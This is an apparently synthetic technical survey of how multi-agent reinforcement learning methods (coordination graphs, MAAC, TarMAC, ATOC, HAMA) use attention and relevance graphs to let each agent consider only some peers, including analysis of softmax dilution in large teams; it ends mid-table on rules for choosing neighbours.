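# Attention and relevance graphs for local coordination in multi-agent reinforcement learning

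## Why would an agent in a large team consider only some of the others?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. An agent may be a warehouse robot, a car at a junction or a unit in a computer game. In a team of two or three, each agent can take all the others into account. In a team of fifty, doing so takes a lot of computation and often doesn't help, so some methods have each agent consider only the peers that are near it or matter to it. Some of these methods select the peers by a fixed rule, such as a maximum distance. Others learn which peers to consider, using attention (a part of a neural network that gives each peer a weight) or a relevance graph, whose links represent how much each agent or object matters to each agent.

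### Agents, policies and critics

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard cooperative problem. At every time step, the environment is in a state $s$. Each of $n$ agents receives an observation $o_i$, which usually shows only part of the state (partial observability), and picks an action $a_i$. The agents' combined actions, called the joint action, move the environment to a new state, with some randomness, and earn a reward that all agents share. In other versions of the problem, each agent receives its own reward $r_i$, and the team tries to maximise the sum.

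An agent's policy $\pi_i$ is the rule by which it turns what it observes into an action. A single observation can miss something that mattered earlier, so the policy often takes in the whole history of observations and actions. The Q-function is the expected sum of future rewards, given the present situation and actions:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ \mathbf{a}_0=\mathbf{a}\right]$$

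The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, the classic way to estimate the function, corrects a table of values after every step:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\right)$$

The large bracket holds a new estimate, which combines the reward just received with the value of the best action $b$ in the next state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. Many newer methods train the policy directly, using a critic, a network that estimates future reward. Actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more likely.

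In centralised training with decentralised execution, the most common arrangement, each agent draws its action from $\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$, using only its observation $o_i$. The critic, which is used only during training, may evaluate $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, using the global state and every agent's action (notation from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### What size does to learning

The most direct way to coordinate a team is to treat it as one agent whose action is the joint action. Ordinary Q-learning then applies, and in a small, fully observed problem it finds the best joint policy. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten such agents have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$. Each Q-learning update takes a maximum over all of them. If each agent's observation also takes one of five values,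 a table over joint observations and joint actions needs about 95 trillion entries. A central learner also needs a communication channel to receive every agent's observation and send every agent its action at each time step.

At the opposite extreme, independent learning has each agent run its own Q-learning on its own observations and treat the others as part of the environment. Its table no longer grows with the joint action space, but its environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. The values it learns are averages over what its teammates did during training, and they become outdated when the teammates change. The usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer holds. Even if learning did converge, the agents could still fail to coordinate. For example, if two agents earn a reward only when both go left or both go right, left and right can have equal value for each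 agent on its own, so neither table contains anything that would make their choices match.

Independent learning does better in practice than this suggests. Amato reports that independent PPO, in which each agent's update uses a critic of its local history, typically performs about as well on standard benchmarks as MAPPO, the same algorithm with a centralised critic. (Both usually share one set of network parameters across the team, so even the "independent" version has some centralisation in it.)

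A critic that sees everything has no clear advantage because its input grows with the team. At 30 numbers per agent, a hundred agents give it 3,000 numbers, many of which may be irrelevant to the agent whose policy it is training. Amato notes that centralised critics often make policy updates noisier, since each update depends on what all the other agents happened to do. He also notes that a version of MAPPO whose designers gave the critic only task-relevant features could outperform the standard one.

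Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain mathematically why ignoring some agents can help. They treat the team's Q-function as a sum of one term $Q_j$ per agent. If agent $i$ cannot affect $Q_j$, that term adds nothing on average to the update of agent $i$'s policy but increases its variance, so dropping the term removes that variance without changing the expected update. The theorem assumes unbiased critics. Syed and Bai also argue, without proving it, that a central critic's estimation error is at least as large as that of a reduced critic, which omits such terms. In 15 simulated runs of a task of allocating resources among nine warehouses, the reduced critics learned faster and with less variance than three centrally trained methods, though those methods may eventually reach comparable rewards.

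Relying on global information also has practical problems. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026) note that off-road robots and search-and-rescue teams have short-range, unreliable radio links, even during training. They add that policies trained with privileged information may generalise poorly when that information is unavailable.

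An agent does not have to be selective just because its team is large. The multi-agent transformer, which Amato also covers, chooses actions one agent at a time, each conditioned on the choices before it. Ten agents with five actions each then have 50 options to consider in total instead of 9.8 million. But every agent's action depends on everyone's observations and on all the earlier choices, so the team needs central control or constant communication while it acts, which local methods also try to avoid.

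### Graphs of agents

A graph can specify exactly which others an agent considers. Each agent is a node, and the adjacency matrix $A$ records the links between them, where $A_{ij} = 1$ if agent $i$ may take agent $j$ into account directly, and 0 otherwise. The matrix need not be symmetric. For example, a car must pay more attention to the car in front than to the one behind. Agent $i$'s neighbourhood is the set of agents $j$ for which $A_{ij} = 1$.

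A hop is one step along a link, and an agent's k-hop neighbourhood is the set of other agents it can reach in at most $k$ hops. If five robots are in a line, each linked to the next, robot 1's one-hop neighbourhood contains only robot 2, and its two-hop neighbourhood also contains robot 3. The powers of the adjacency matrix $A$ can be used to find these neighbourhoods in any graph, because entry $(i,j)$ of $A^k$ counts the routes of exactly $k$ steps from $i$ to $j$.

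Information travels over the graph by message passing. Each agent holds a vector $h_i$, sends it along its links, and updates its own vector from those it receives. A simple version is

$$h_i^{(k+1)} = \sigma\left(W_1 h_i^{(k)} + W_2 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} h_j^{(k)}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the neighbourhood, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. After $k$ rounds, $h_i$ can depend on anything within $k$ hops and on nothing beyond. Robot 5 cannot influence robot 1 before the fourth round. Attention replaces the plain sum with a weighted one.

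Considering only some of the others reduces the number of messages agents send. If 100 agents all message each other, they send 9,900 messages per time step. If each agent has a communication budget of five, meaning it may exchange messages with five peers per time step, they send 500.

### Near, in contact, or relevant

A link between two agents can mean that they are close together, that they can communicate, or that one affects the other's reward. Papers often use one of these as a stand-in for another, which can be badly wrong. For example, two cars on opposite sides of a motorway barrier are metres apart but irrelevant to each other. Two delivery drones at opposite ends of a city matter a good deal to each other if both are heading for the last free charging point, even though they may be unable to communicate.

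*Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) defines agent $j$ as relevant to agent $i$'s reward ($C_{ij} = 1$) if and only if that reward depends on agent $j$'s action. In some of its test games, the relevant agents are those within a set distance on a ring, so nearness and relevance coincide by construction. In another, the graph is not a geometric ring, and agents that pick the same resource as their neighbours must share its reward.

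Communication needs its own graph. For Shaik and colleagues, a link means an available channel, which can appear or vanish as the agents move. *Distributed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Directed Coordination Graph* (2022) starts with a graph of who must coordinate with whom and uses it to derive a separate graph of who must communicate during learning. The derived graph can be much denser, because one coordination link between two clusters of agents means that every agent in one cluster must be linked to every agent in the other.

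One agent can be relevant to another in different ways. Syed and Bai, following *Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Induced Local Value Functions* (2022), use a separate graph for each. One graph links an agent to those whose state and action affect its next state, another to those whose state it observes, and a third to those whose state and action enter its reward. Their example is a building with a temperature controller in each zone. Heat passes through shared walls, so adjacent zones affect each other's state. If each controller measures only its own zone's temperature and is rewarded only for keeping that temperature right, the observation and reward graphs have no links between zones.

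Such a controller still cannot ignore its neighbours, because heat from next door changes its temperature one step later, and heat from two rooms away arrives after that. Its current reward depends on one zone, but its Q-function, which adds up future rewards, depends on every zone whose heat can arrive within the time horizon. Syed and Bai call this larger group the value dependency set, and prove that an agent's Q-function depends only on the states and actions of the agents in it. The set can be the whole team. In one of their examples the agents form a chain, each observes only itself and the agent on one side, and only the agent on the other side affects its state. Every graph is sparse, but over time influence runs both ways along the chain, so every agent ends up in every other agent's set and ignoring any of them is an approximation.

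### Where the idea came from

Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr (2002), in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, brought the coordination graph into reinforcement learning. They approximate the team's Q-function by a sum of local functions, each involving only a few agents. In their example, a warehouse section manager's results depend on her own stock and the sales manager's prices, but the customer support team affects her only through its effect on sales.

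Two agents share a link in the coordination graph if some local function contains both their actions. With four agents, the function might be

$$Q = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)$$

To find the best joint action, the procedure eliminates agents one at a time. Agent 4 appears only in $Q_2$ and $Q_4$, so it works out its best reply to every combination of $a_2$ and $a_3$ and passes on the resulting values as a new function $f_4(a_2,a_3)$. Agent 3 does the same and leaves $f_3(a_1,a_2)$, then agent 2 leaves $f_2(a_1)$, and agent 1 picks its best action. In a second pass, the other agents go in reverse order, each using its best reply to the actions already chosen. The resulting joint action exactly maximizes the sum. For ten agents in a ring with five actions each, the procedure compares 1,030 values instead of 9,765,625. The computation grows exponentially with the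 graph's induced width, roughly the number of agents that must settle their actions together, so in a dense graph it can again grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Guestrin and colleagues tested the idea on simulated computer networks of up to 18 machines, with one agent per machine deciding whether to reboot it. A network of $n$ machines has $9^n$ states and $2^n$ joint actions, but about $600n$ samples were enough to learn policies comparable to those of a planning method that knew the full model. The comparison somewhat favors the learner, because the researchers used the known model to construct its features.

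In a separate 2002 paper, Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller let the coordination graph change with the state, and Kok and Vlassis (2004) built on that version in *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning*. For example, two cleaning robots need to coordinate when they are in the same room but can otherwise ignore each other. Kok and Vlassis tested this idea on two predators hunting one prey on a 10-by-10 grid. The predators capture the prey when both are next to it and only one moves onto it, and each loses 50 points if they collide. They learned values for joint actions only when they were within two cells of each other or both within two cells of the prey, which covers 1,248 of the 9,702 possible states. In all other states, each predator ignored both the other's action and its position.

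| Method | Average capture time | Q-values stored |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 16.86 | 97,020 |
| Hand-written policy | 14.43 | – |
| Sparse cooperative Q-learning | 13.14 | 32,190 |
| One central learner | 12.87 | 242,550 |

The sparse learner came within about 2% of the central learner's capture time with a table 13% as large. The independent learners never settled, because a predator that stepped onto the prey got a reward or a heavy penalty depending on what its partner did, and both outcomes went into the same table entry. Kok and Vlassis also ran an older scheme in which each predator always averages the other's values into its own. It did worst, with capture times oscillating around 33 steps, because one predator's exploratory mistakes lowered the other's estimates in states where the two didn't need to coordinate. Two predators are not a large team, but the result shows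 that attending to an irrelevant peer can do harm.

In both studies, people supplied the structure. Kok and Vlassis attributed the small remaining gap to coordination rules they had left out, and named learning the rules as future work. *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) takes up that problem. Game abstraction replaces the full multi-agent problem with a smaller, easier one. Earlier versions often relied on fixed rules, such as distance, which Liu and colleagues consider too hard to write for large and changing environments. Their method starts with a link between every pair of agents and learns which links to cut.

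### Three choices

Methods of this kind differ mainly in three choices, the first of which is which agents count as candidates. The candidates may be the whole team, as in Liu and colleagues' method, or only the agents within some radius or radio range. A tight limit reduces computation, but no later step can recover an agent it excludes.

The method can then treat all the candidates alike or use attention to distinguish between them. Soft attention gives every candidate a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, while hard attention keeps or drops each one. Liu and colleagues combine the two, using hard attention to cut links and then soft attention to weight those that remain.

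Agents can select which others to consider during training, while acting, or both. Liu and colleagues built two versions of their method. GA-AC puts the selection in the critic, so it affects what the agents learn but adds no messages when they act. GA-Comm puts it in the policy, so the agents must exchange vectors at every time step, even after training. Shaik and colleagues use messages between neighbours for both learning and acting, without a central critic.

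## How does attention weigh an agent's peers?

Soft attention recomputes every peer's weight at each time step from what the agents currently observe. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) set out the formula for weighing words in machine translation, and many multi-agent methods borrow it to weigh other agents.

### Queries, keys and values

Suppose a vector $e_j$ describes each agent's situation. Three learned matrices turn these vectors into a query $q_i = W_q e_i$ for the agent doing the weighing, and a key $k_j = W_k e_j$ and a value $v_j = V e_j$ for each peer. The query encodes which kind of peer matters to agent $i$ at the moment, and the key encodes which kind of peer agent $j$ is. The value is the information that agent $i$ gets from agent $j$. The calculation has three steps:

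$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad x_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is high when the query and key point in the same direction, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each of these two vectors. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and $x_i$ is the weighted average of the peers' values.

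For example, say agent 1 has the query $(2,1,0,1)$ and its three peers have the keys $(2,1,3,1)$, $(1,0,2,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$. The dot products are 6, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}=2$ gives scores of 3, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 23.80, gives weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the peers' values are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, agent 1 receives $(0.886, 0.156)$, which is close to the first peer's value but includes a contribution from every peer. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change the weights.

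Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the first peer's weight would be 0.98. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, so training hardly changes the weights.

Attention with one set of matrices produces one average, so a car that needs to know about both the car ahead and a car crossing its path would get a blend of the two. Multi-head attention runs several copies of the calculation in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins the results into one longer vector. One head can then give the most weight to the car ahead and another to the crossing car. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with vectors of 64 numbers instead of one head with 512, which kept the total computation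 about the same.

### Attention in the critic

Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used attention to build a central critic. Their method is called MAAC, for multi-actor-attention-critic. It estimates agent $i$'s future reward as

$$Q_i(o,a) = f_i\big(e_i,\, x_i\big), \qquad e_i = g_i(o_i,a_i), \qquad x_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\, h(V e_j)$$

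A one-layer network $g_i$ encodes the agent's own observation and action, and $h$ is a simple nonlinear function. A two-layer network $f_i$ turns the agent's encoding and the weighted average of its peers into the estimate. The weights come from a softmax, with $\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp(e_j^\top W_k^\top W_q e_i)$ after scaling. Iqbal and Sha used four attention heads.

The vector $x_i$ has the same length however many peers the agent has. In MADDPG, a 2017 method by Lowe and colleagues, each agent has its own critic, which takes the concatenated observations and actions of all agents as input. With 100 agents and 30 numbers per agent, the 100 critics have 300,000 inputs in total. MAAC encodes each agent once, so it has 3,000 inputs.

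All agents share $W_q$, $W_k$ and $V$, and training fits all their estimates together by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q_i(o,a)-y_i\big)^2\right], \qquad y_i = r_i+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bar Q_i(o',a')-\lambda\log\pi_i(a_i'\mid o_i')\right]$$

Here $\bar Q_i$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The last term comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random so that the agent keeps exploring. Iqbal and Sha treat the agents' estimates as related tasks that share features, so each agent's experience helps train the matrices they all use. They argue that this holds even between opponents, whose rewards differ.

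The critic also has to separate an agent's own contribution from its teammates'. For this, MAAC subtracts a baseline, which is the average value of the agent's possible actions while everyone else's actions stay fixed:

$$A_i(o,a) = Q_i(o,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i'\mid o_i)\, Q_i\big(o,(a_i',a_{\setminus i})\big)$$

The symbol $a_{\setminus i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 10 and 6, and picks each half of the time. The baseline is their average, 8, so the actions have advantages of +2 and −2. If the teammates do something that adds 100 to both values, the values rise to 110 and 106 but the advantages stay the same, so the agent gets no credit for what its teammates did. The idea comes from COMA, a 2018 method by Foerster and colleagues, which requires a team reward and the same set of actions for every agent, while MAAC requires neither. Iqbal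 and Sha compute the baseline in one pass by removing the agent's own action from its encoding and having the network output a value for every action.

MAAC uses centralised training with decentralised execution, so its attention influences what an agent learns but gives the agent no information about its peers while it acts.

### When equal weights are enough

Iqbal and Sha tested MAAC in three simulated tasks, running each method with six random seeds and roughly the same number of parameters. In Cooperative Treasure Collection, hunters pick up coloured treasure and take it to the bank of the matching colour. The closest competitor was MADDPG+SAC, which combines MADDPG's critic with MAAC's learning algorithm. MAAC's reward, normalised by the range of rewards in the task, was higher than MADDPG+SAC's by 17% with 4 agents, 98% with 8 and 208% with 12.

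In Rover-Tower, four rovers cannot see their surroundings, but four towers can see the rovers and their destinations. Each episode pairs every rover with a random tower, which can send it one of five signals. Both members of a pair lose reward in proportion to the rover's distance from its destination. MADDPG also did well with eight agents, but its performance fell as Iqbal and Sha added more agents, while MAAC's did not.

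To see how much the weights themselves contributed, they also trained a version that gives each of the $N-1$ peers a weight of $1/(N-1)$. In Cooperative Navigation, where agents spread out over a set of landmarks, it nearly tied with the full method:

| Critic | Average reward, Cooperative Navigation |
|---|---|
| MAAC | −1.74 ± 0.05 |
| MAAC with equal weights | −1.76 ± 0.05 |
| COMA+SAC | −1.89 ± 0.07 |
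| MADDPG+SAC | −2.09 ± 0.12 |

Equal weights were also competitive in Treasure Collection, but they did poorly in Rover-Tower. Iqbal and Sha attribute the difference to which agents determine each agent's reward. In the first two tasks, agents largely share their rewards, and each agent's own observation is enough to predict them fairly well, so the critic doesn't need information from any particular peer. In Rover-Tower, a rover's reward depends on a destination that only its own tower reports, and an equal-weight average mixes that tower's information with that of three towers guiding other rovers. Independent learners, whose critics ignore all other agents, also did surprisingly well in Treasure Collection and very poorly in Rover-Tower.

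Equal weights were competitive in the same task with eight agents, so picking the right peers probably doesn't explain most of the 17, 98 and 208% gains over MADDPG+SAC. The fixed-length summary and the shared critic are likelier causes. Iqbal and Sha suspect that MADDPG's long input holds it back in this task.

In Rover-Tower the weights did settle where one would hope. A trained critic put most of a rover's weight on its own tower and almost none on the other rovers, though nothing in the training labelled the right tower. (Whether large weights generally mark the peers that matter is a separate question.)

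An independent use of MAAC gave weaker results. Villarrubia-Martin, Rodriguez-Benitez and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railways Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had three simulated rail companies set ticket prices, with default settings and three seeds. When all passengers were business travellers, MAAC's weights stayed uniform and the companies' total profit was 5,636, more than with random pricing (5,061) but less than with independent learners (6,487). When students were added, one company's weights became more concentrated and total profit with MAAC was 9,098, ahead of random pricing (8,626) and independent learners (7,884). The researchers credit attention for this, but MAAC's standard deviation across the three runs was 2,918, so its lead could easily be luck. Each company also had only two peers, while attention is meant for larger groups.

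### Attention while acting

Attention can also sit in the policy, where it weighs messages that agents send while they act. In *TarMAC* (2018), by Das, Gervet and colleagues, every agent broadcasts a message with two parts: a signature $k_i$, which plays the role of the key, and a value $v_i$. Each receiver $j$ computes a query from its own memory, weighs all the messages by softmax, and feeds the weighted sum into its policy at the next time step:

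$$\alpha_{ji} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q_j\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_{ji}v_i$$

The receiver weighs the messages, but each sender influences the weight its message gets through the signature it sends. An agent standing on a blue square can send a signature that matches the queries of agents looking for blue, and put its coordinates in the value. This lets it address a kind of agent without specifying individual recipients. Das and colleagues found that including the receiver's own message in the sum helps, for instance when an agent has reached its goal and only needs to stay there.

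They compared TarMAC with a version that averages all messages equally. Four agents, each seeing a small patch of a coloured grid, had to find particular colours. The table shows average success rates over five seeds:

| Task | No messages | Averaged messages | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seek red, 30×30 grid | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| All seek red, 50×50 grid | 83.6% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Two seek red, one green, one blue, 50×50 grid | 69.1% | 82.4% | 85.8% |

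Weighing the messages helped only when the agents had different goals. This fits the Rover-Tower result but qualifies Iqbal and Sha's explanation, because here all agents received the same reward, the fraction of the team on target. Even with a shared reward, unequal weights can be useful if different agents need information from different peers. The evidence is thin, though, because the gap is 3.4 points and both results have standard errors above 2.

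In a harder test, up to 20 simulated cars crossed four connected junctions, each seeing only the 3-by-3 area around it. Without messages, 74.1% of episodes succeeded. CommNet, an earlier method by Sukhbaatar and colleagues that averages messages, reached 78.9%, and TarMAC reached 84.6%. TarMAC's success rate rose to 97.1% when the agents exchanged a second round of messages before each action, with new queries and signatures based on the first round. This second round improved the success rate more than attention did. Messages containing one number worked almost as well as those containing 64.

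TarMAC doesn't reduce the number of messages, because every car still receives every broadcast, including those it gives a weight near zero. Das and colleagues also point out that these weights never quite reach zero, so an agent among competitors always leaks a little of its state to them. For competitive settings, they added a gate from another method, IC3Net, that lets each agent first decide whether to send anything. When ten predators searched for a stationary prey, they took 52.4 steps on average with IC3Net alone and 41.7 with the two methods combined.

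ATOC, which Jiang and Lu (2018) introduced in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, uses the word "attention" differently. Every 15 time steps in their experiments, a small network called the attention unit takes an agent's encoded observation and intended action and outputs the probability that the agent should communicate. If the agent is to communicate, it forms a group with at most $m$ others that it can see. It picks the nearest agents that are not yet in a group, then agents from other groups, then agents that have started their own groups. A recurrent network combines the members' encodings and returns a modified one to each member. An agent that belongs to two groups carries information from one to the other.

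The attention unit learns from the benefit of talking. For a group $G_i$, Jiang and Lu compare the critic's estimates for the actions the members chose with communication, $a_j$, and those they would have chosen without it, $\bar a_j$:

$$\Delta Q_i = \frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{j\in G_i}\Big(Q(o_j,a_j)-Q(o_j,\bar a_j)\Big)$$

ATOC rescales these differences to between 0 and 1 at the end of each episode and trains the unit to predict them. The unit's output determines when an agent communicates, while distance and a few fixed rules determine with whom. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) lists ATOC and TarMAC together under targeted communication, but it too notes that ATOC's agents cannot choose their partners freely.

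With 50 agents and 50 landmarks, ATOC's agents occupied 92% of the landmarks, against 22% for the same method trained without communication and 12% for CommNet. When Jiang and Lu tested the trained policies with 100 agents and 100 landmarks, ATOC still reached 89%. Switching off communication after training with 50 agents cut ATOC's occupancy to 40%, so the agents did use the messages. However, CommNet averages messages from the whole team, while ATOC's messages come from nearby agents. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of ATOC's advantage over CommNet comes from deciding when to talk and how much comes from talking only to neighbours.

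### Weighing groups as well as agents

If a team contains or faces different kinds of agents, one softmax over everyone makes them all compete for the same weight. Ryu, Shin and Park (2020), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Hierarchical Graph Attention Network*, split the weighing into two levels. The designer first sorts all agents into groups $C_1,\dots,C_K$, such as predators, prey and obstacles. Agent $i$ then computes

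$$\bar h_i^k = \sum_{j\in C_k\cap V(i)}\alpha_{ij}^k h_{ij}^k, \qquad h_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_i^k\,\bar h_i^k$$

where $V(i)$ is the set of agents it can see and $h_{ij}^k$ encodes agent $j$'s state in relation to its own. The weights $\alpha_{ij}^k$ sum to 1 within each group, and the weights $\beta_i^k$ sum to 1 across groups. If a predator gives the prey group a weight of 0.8 and one prey 0.5 within that group, that prey counts for 0.4 overall. Small networks compute the scores instead of dot products. The method, HAMA, uses this structure in both the critic and the policy, but it needs no messages, because each agent works only with what it observes itself.

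Ryu and colleagues took HAMA apart in a game of three predators against three prey. All versions of the predators hunted the same HAMA-trained prey:

| Predators | Score |
|---|---|
| One graph, attention over agents (MAAC) | 0.07 |
| Groups, no attention | 0.57 |
| Groups, attention over groups only | 0.37 |
| Groups, attention over agents only | 1.03 |
| Groups, attention over both (HAMA) | 1.19 |

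Sorting the agents into groups beat MAAC even without attention, and adding attention over agents accounted for most of the remaining improvement. Attention over groups hurt performance when used alone but improved it when combined with attention over agents. The first row overstates the effect of grouping, since MAAC also lacks HAMA's encoding in the policy. Still, much of the result depends on people specifying by hand which agents belong together.

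HAMA's policies also transferred to larger teams. After training with 3 agents in Cooperative Navigation, HAMA's agents occupied 90% of the landmarks in teams of 50 and 96% in teams of 100, compared with 70% and 81% for ATOC. Ryu and colleagues shrank the agents to fit them all in this test, which makes collisions rarer than in a crowded world.

### A recent critic built on graph attention

Researchers still build critics along these lines. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, trained small teams of wheeled robots to reach targets without colliding. Their critic uses a graph attention network, in which a robot weighs only the robots it has links to, here those within communication range. It computes the score from both robots' features $h_i$ and $h_j$:

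$$s_{ij} = u^\top\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big([W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big)$$

The double bar joins two vectors end to end, $u$ is a learned vector, and LeakyReLU is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The score is therefore the sum of one part that depends only on $h_i$ and another that depends only on $h_j$. The first part is the same for all of robot $i$'s neighbours, and adding the same number to every score does not change the weights. As printed, the formula therefore has no working query, and two robots with the same neighbours get exactly the same weights even if they are heading for different targets.

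Brody and Alon (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, found a related flaw in the original graph attention network: it ranks neighbours in the same order for every receiver. Their corrected version, GATv2, reorders the operations so that the two agents' features mix before the nonlinear step. It outperformed the original on 12 benchmarks with the same number of parameters. The correction could make a large difference in a task like Rover-Tower, where each rover needs to attend to a different tower.

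Xiao and colleagues report success in 99% of 100 trials with the graph critic and 84% without it when arrival meant stopping within a metre of the target. With a limit of 0.3 metres, the rates were 95% and 72%. They did not test equal weights, so the gain may come from pooling the neighbours' information rather than from how attention weighs it. Success fell from 88% with five robots to 68% with eight. They attribute this drop to congestion, in which robots that have arrived block the way and a separate safety filter keeps the others from pushing through.

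*MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes such a critic, but notes that it adds parameters to train and passes its own estimation errors on to the policy.

### Dilution in large teams

Softmax gives every peer some weight, and in a large team these small weights add up. Suppose one peer is relevant and scores 3 above all the others, which tie. Among $n$ peers its weight is

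$$\alpha = \frac{e^3}{e^3+(n-1)}, \qquad e^3\approx 20.09$$

| Peers | Weight of the relevant peer | Combined weight of the rest | Score gap that would restore the nine-peer weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 3.0 |
| 99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 5.5 |
| 999 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 7.8 |

In the last row, the relevant peer still has 20 times the weight of any other peer, but 98% of what the agent receives comes from irrelevant peers.

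That overstates the loss somewhat, because irrelevant information can cancel out. If the other peers' values vary independently around zero and are typically as large as the relevant peer's, their weighted sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n-1}$. The relevant peer's contribution is then about 7 times as large as this noise among 9 peers, twice as large among 99, and 0.6 times as large among 999.

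Training can offset dilution by widening the gaps between scores. The last column shows that the gap needs to grow by only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in peers, consistent with the logarithmic rule that *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives. This works if the agents' observations clearly distinguish the relevant peer and the team trains with as many agents as it will have when it acts.

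A change in team size after training is harder to handle. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every softmax weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of items. They trained a small network to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharply focused at that size, but the weights became more equal as the sets grew. A TarMAC team that trains with 10 agents and then acts with 100 runs the same risk, while MAAC's policies avoid it because they use no attention after training.

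The gap also has practical limits. In two language models that Veličković and colleagues examined, the difference between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in one and 5.8 in the other. A peer that scored 5.7 above everyone else would get a weight of 0.75 among 99 others and 0.23 among 999 others. Larger gaps need larger numbers in the matrices, which encourage overfitting and make the wrong item more likely to get the top score.

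One remedy is to scale the scores with the number of peers, $n$. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies every score by $s\log n$, where $s$ is learned. If the scaled gap between the relevant peer's score and the others' is 3 among 9 peers, the same raw scores give a gap of 6.3 among 99 and 9.4 among 999, and the relevant peer's weight rises to 0.84 and 0.93. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, cites a theoretical result that scaling with $\log n$ is necessary to keep attention sharp. Both works concern long inputs to a single model, and a team of agents may behave differently. Some methods instead replace softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero, but according to *S2RL* (2022), a direct replacement makes multi-agent learning worse.

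Several heads can help, but only if they compute different averages. If two peers matter equally, a single head can give each at most half the weight, whereas two heads can each focus on one. Two heads can also undo dilution. Suppose that, among the 99 peers above, one head produces the diluted average $x_1$ and a second head, with the same value matrix, weighs everyone equally and produces $x_2$. Then $6.19\,x_1 - 5.19\,x_2$ is exactly the relevant peer's value, and a later layer of the network could learn to compute it. But this magnifies any errors in the two averages, and it works only if the first head gives all the other peers equal weight. The right multipliers also depend on the size of the team, and among 999 peers they are 53.3 and −52.3.

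The experiments with MAAC and TarMAC hardly test any of this, because the results above stop at 12 agents in MAAC's numerical comparison and 20 cars in TarMAC's. ATOC and HAMA ran with 100 agents, but no agent weighed all 99 peers. ATOC caps the size of a group, and in the HAMA experiments each agent saw at most the three nearest members of each group. With three candidates, a peer that scores 3 above the other two gets a weight of 0.91, however large the team is.

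## How is an agent limited to its neighbours?

Attention divides its weight among an agent's candidates, so a short list of candidates keeps that weight from being diluted. The simplest way to keep the list short is with a rule that the designer writes before training.

### Rules for choosing neighbours

| Neighbours | What the rule needs | Number of neighbours | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
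| Everyone within a radius | Distances, or a radio with that range | Varies with crowding | Too many in a crowd, none in open space |
| The $k$ nearest | Distances, to rank the candidates | Always $k$ | Drops close agents in a crowd, adds irrelevant ones in open space |
| Everyone in the field of view | The agent's own sensors | Varies | Misses agents behind a wall or just out of view |
| Agents at the other end of a road, cable or other physical link | A map | Set by the map | Ignores how heavily each link is used, and effects from further away |

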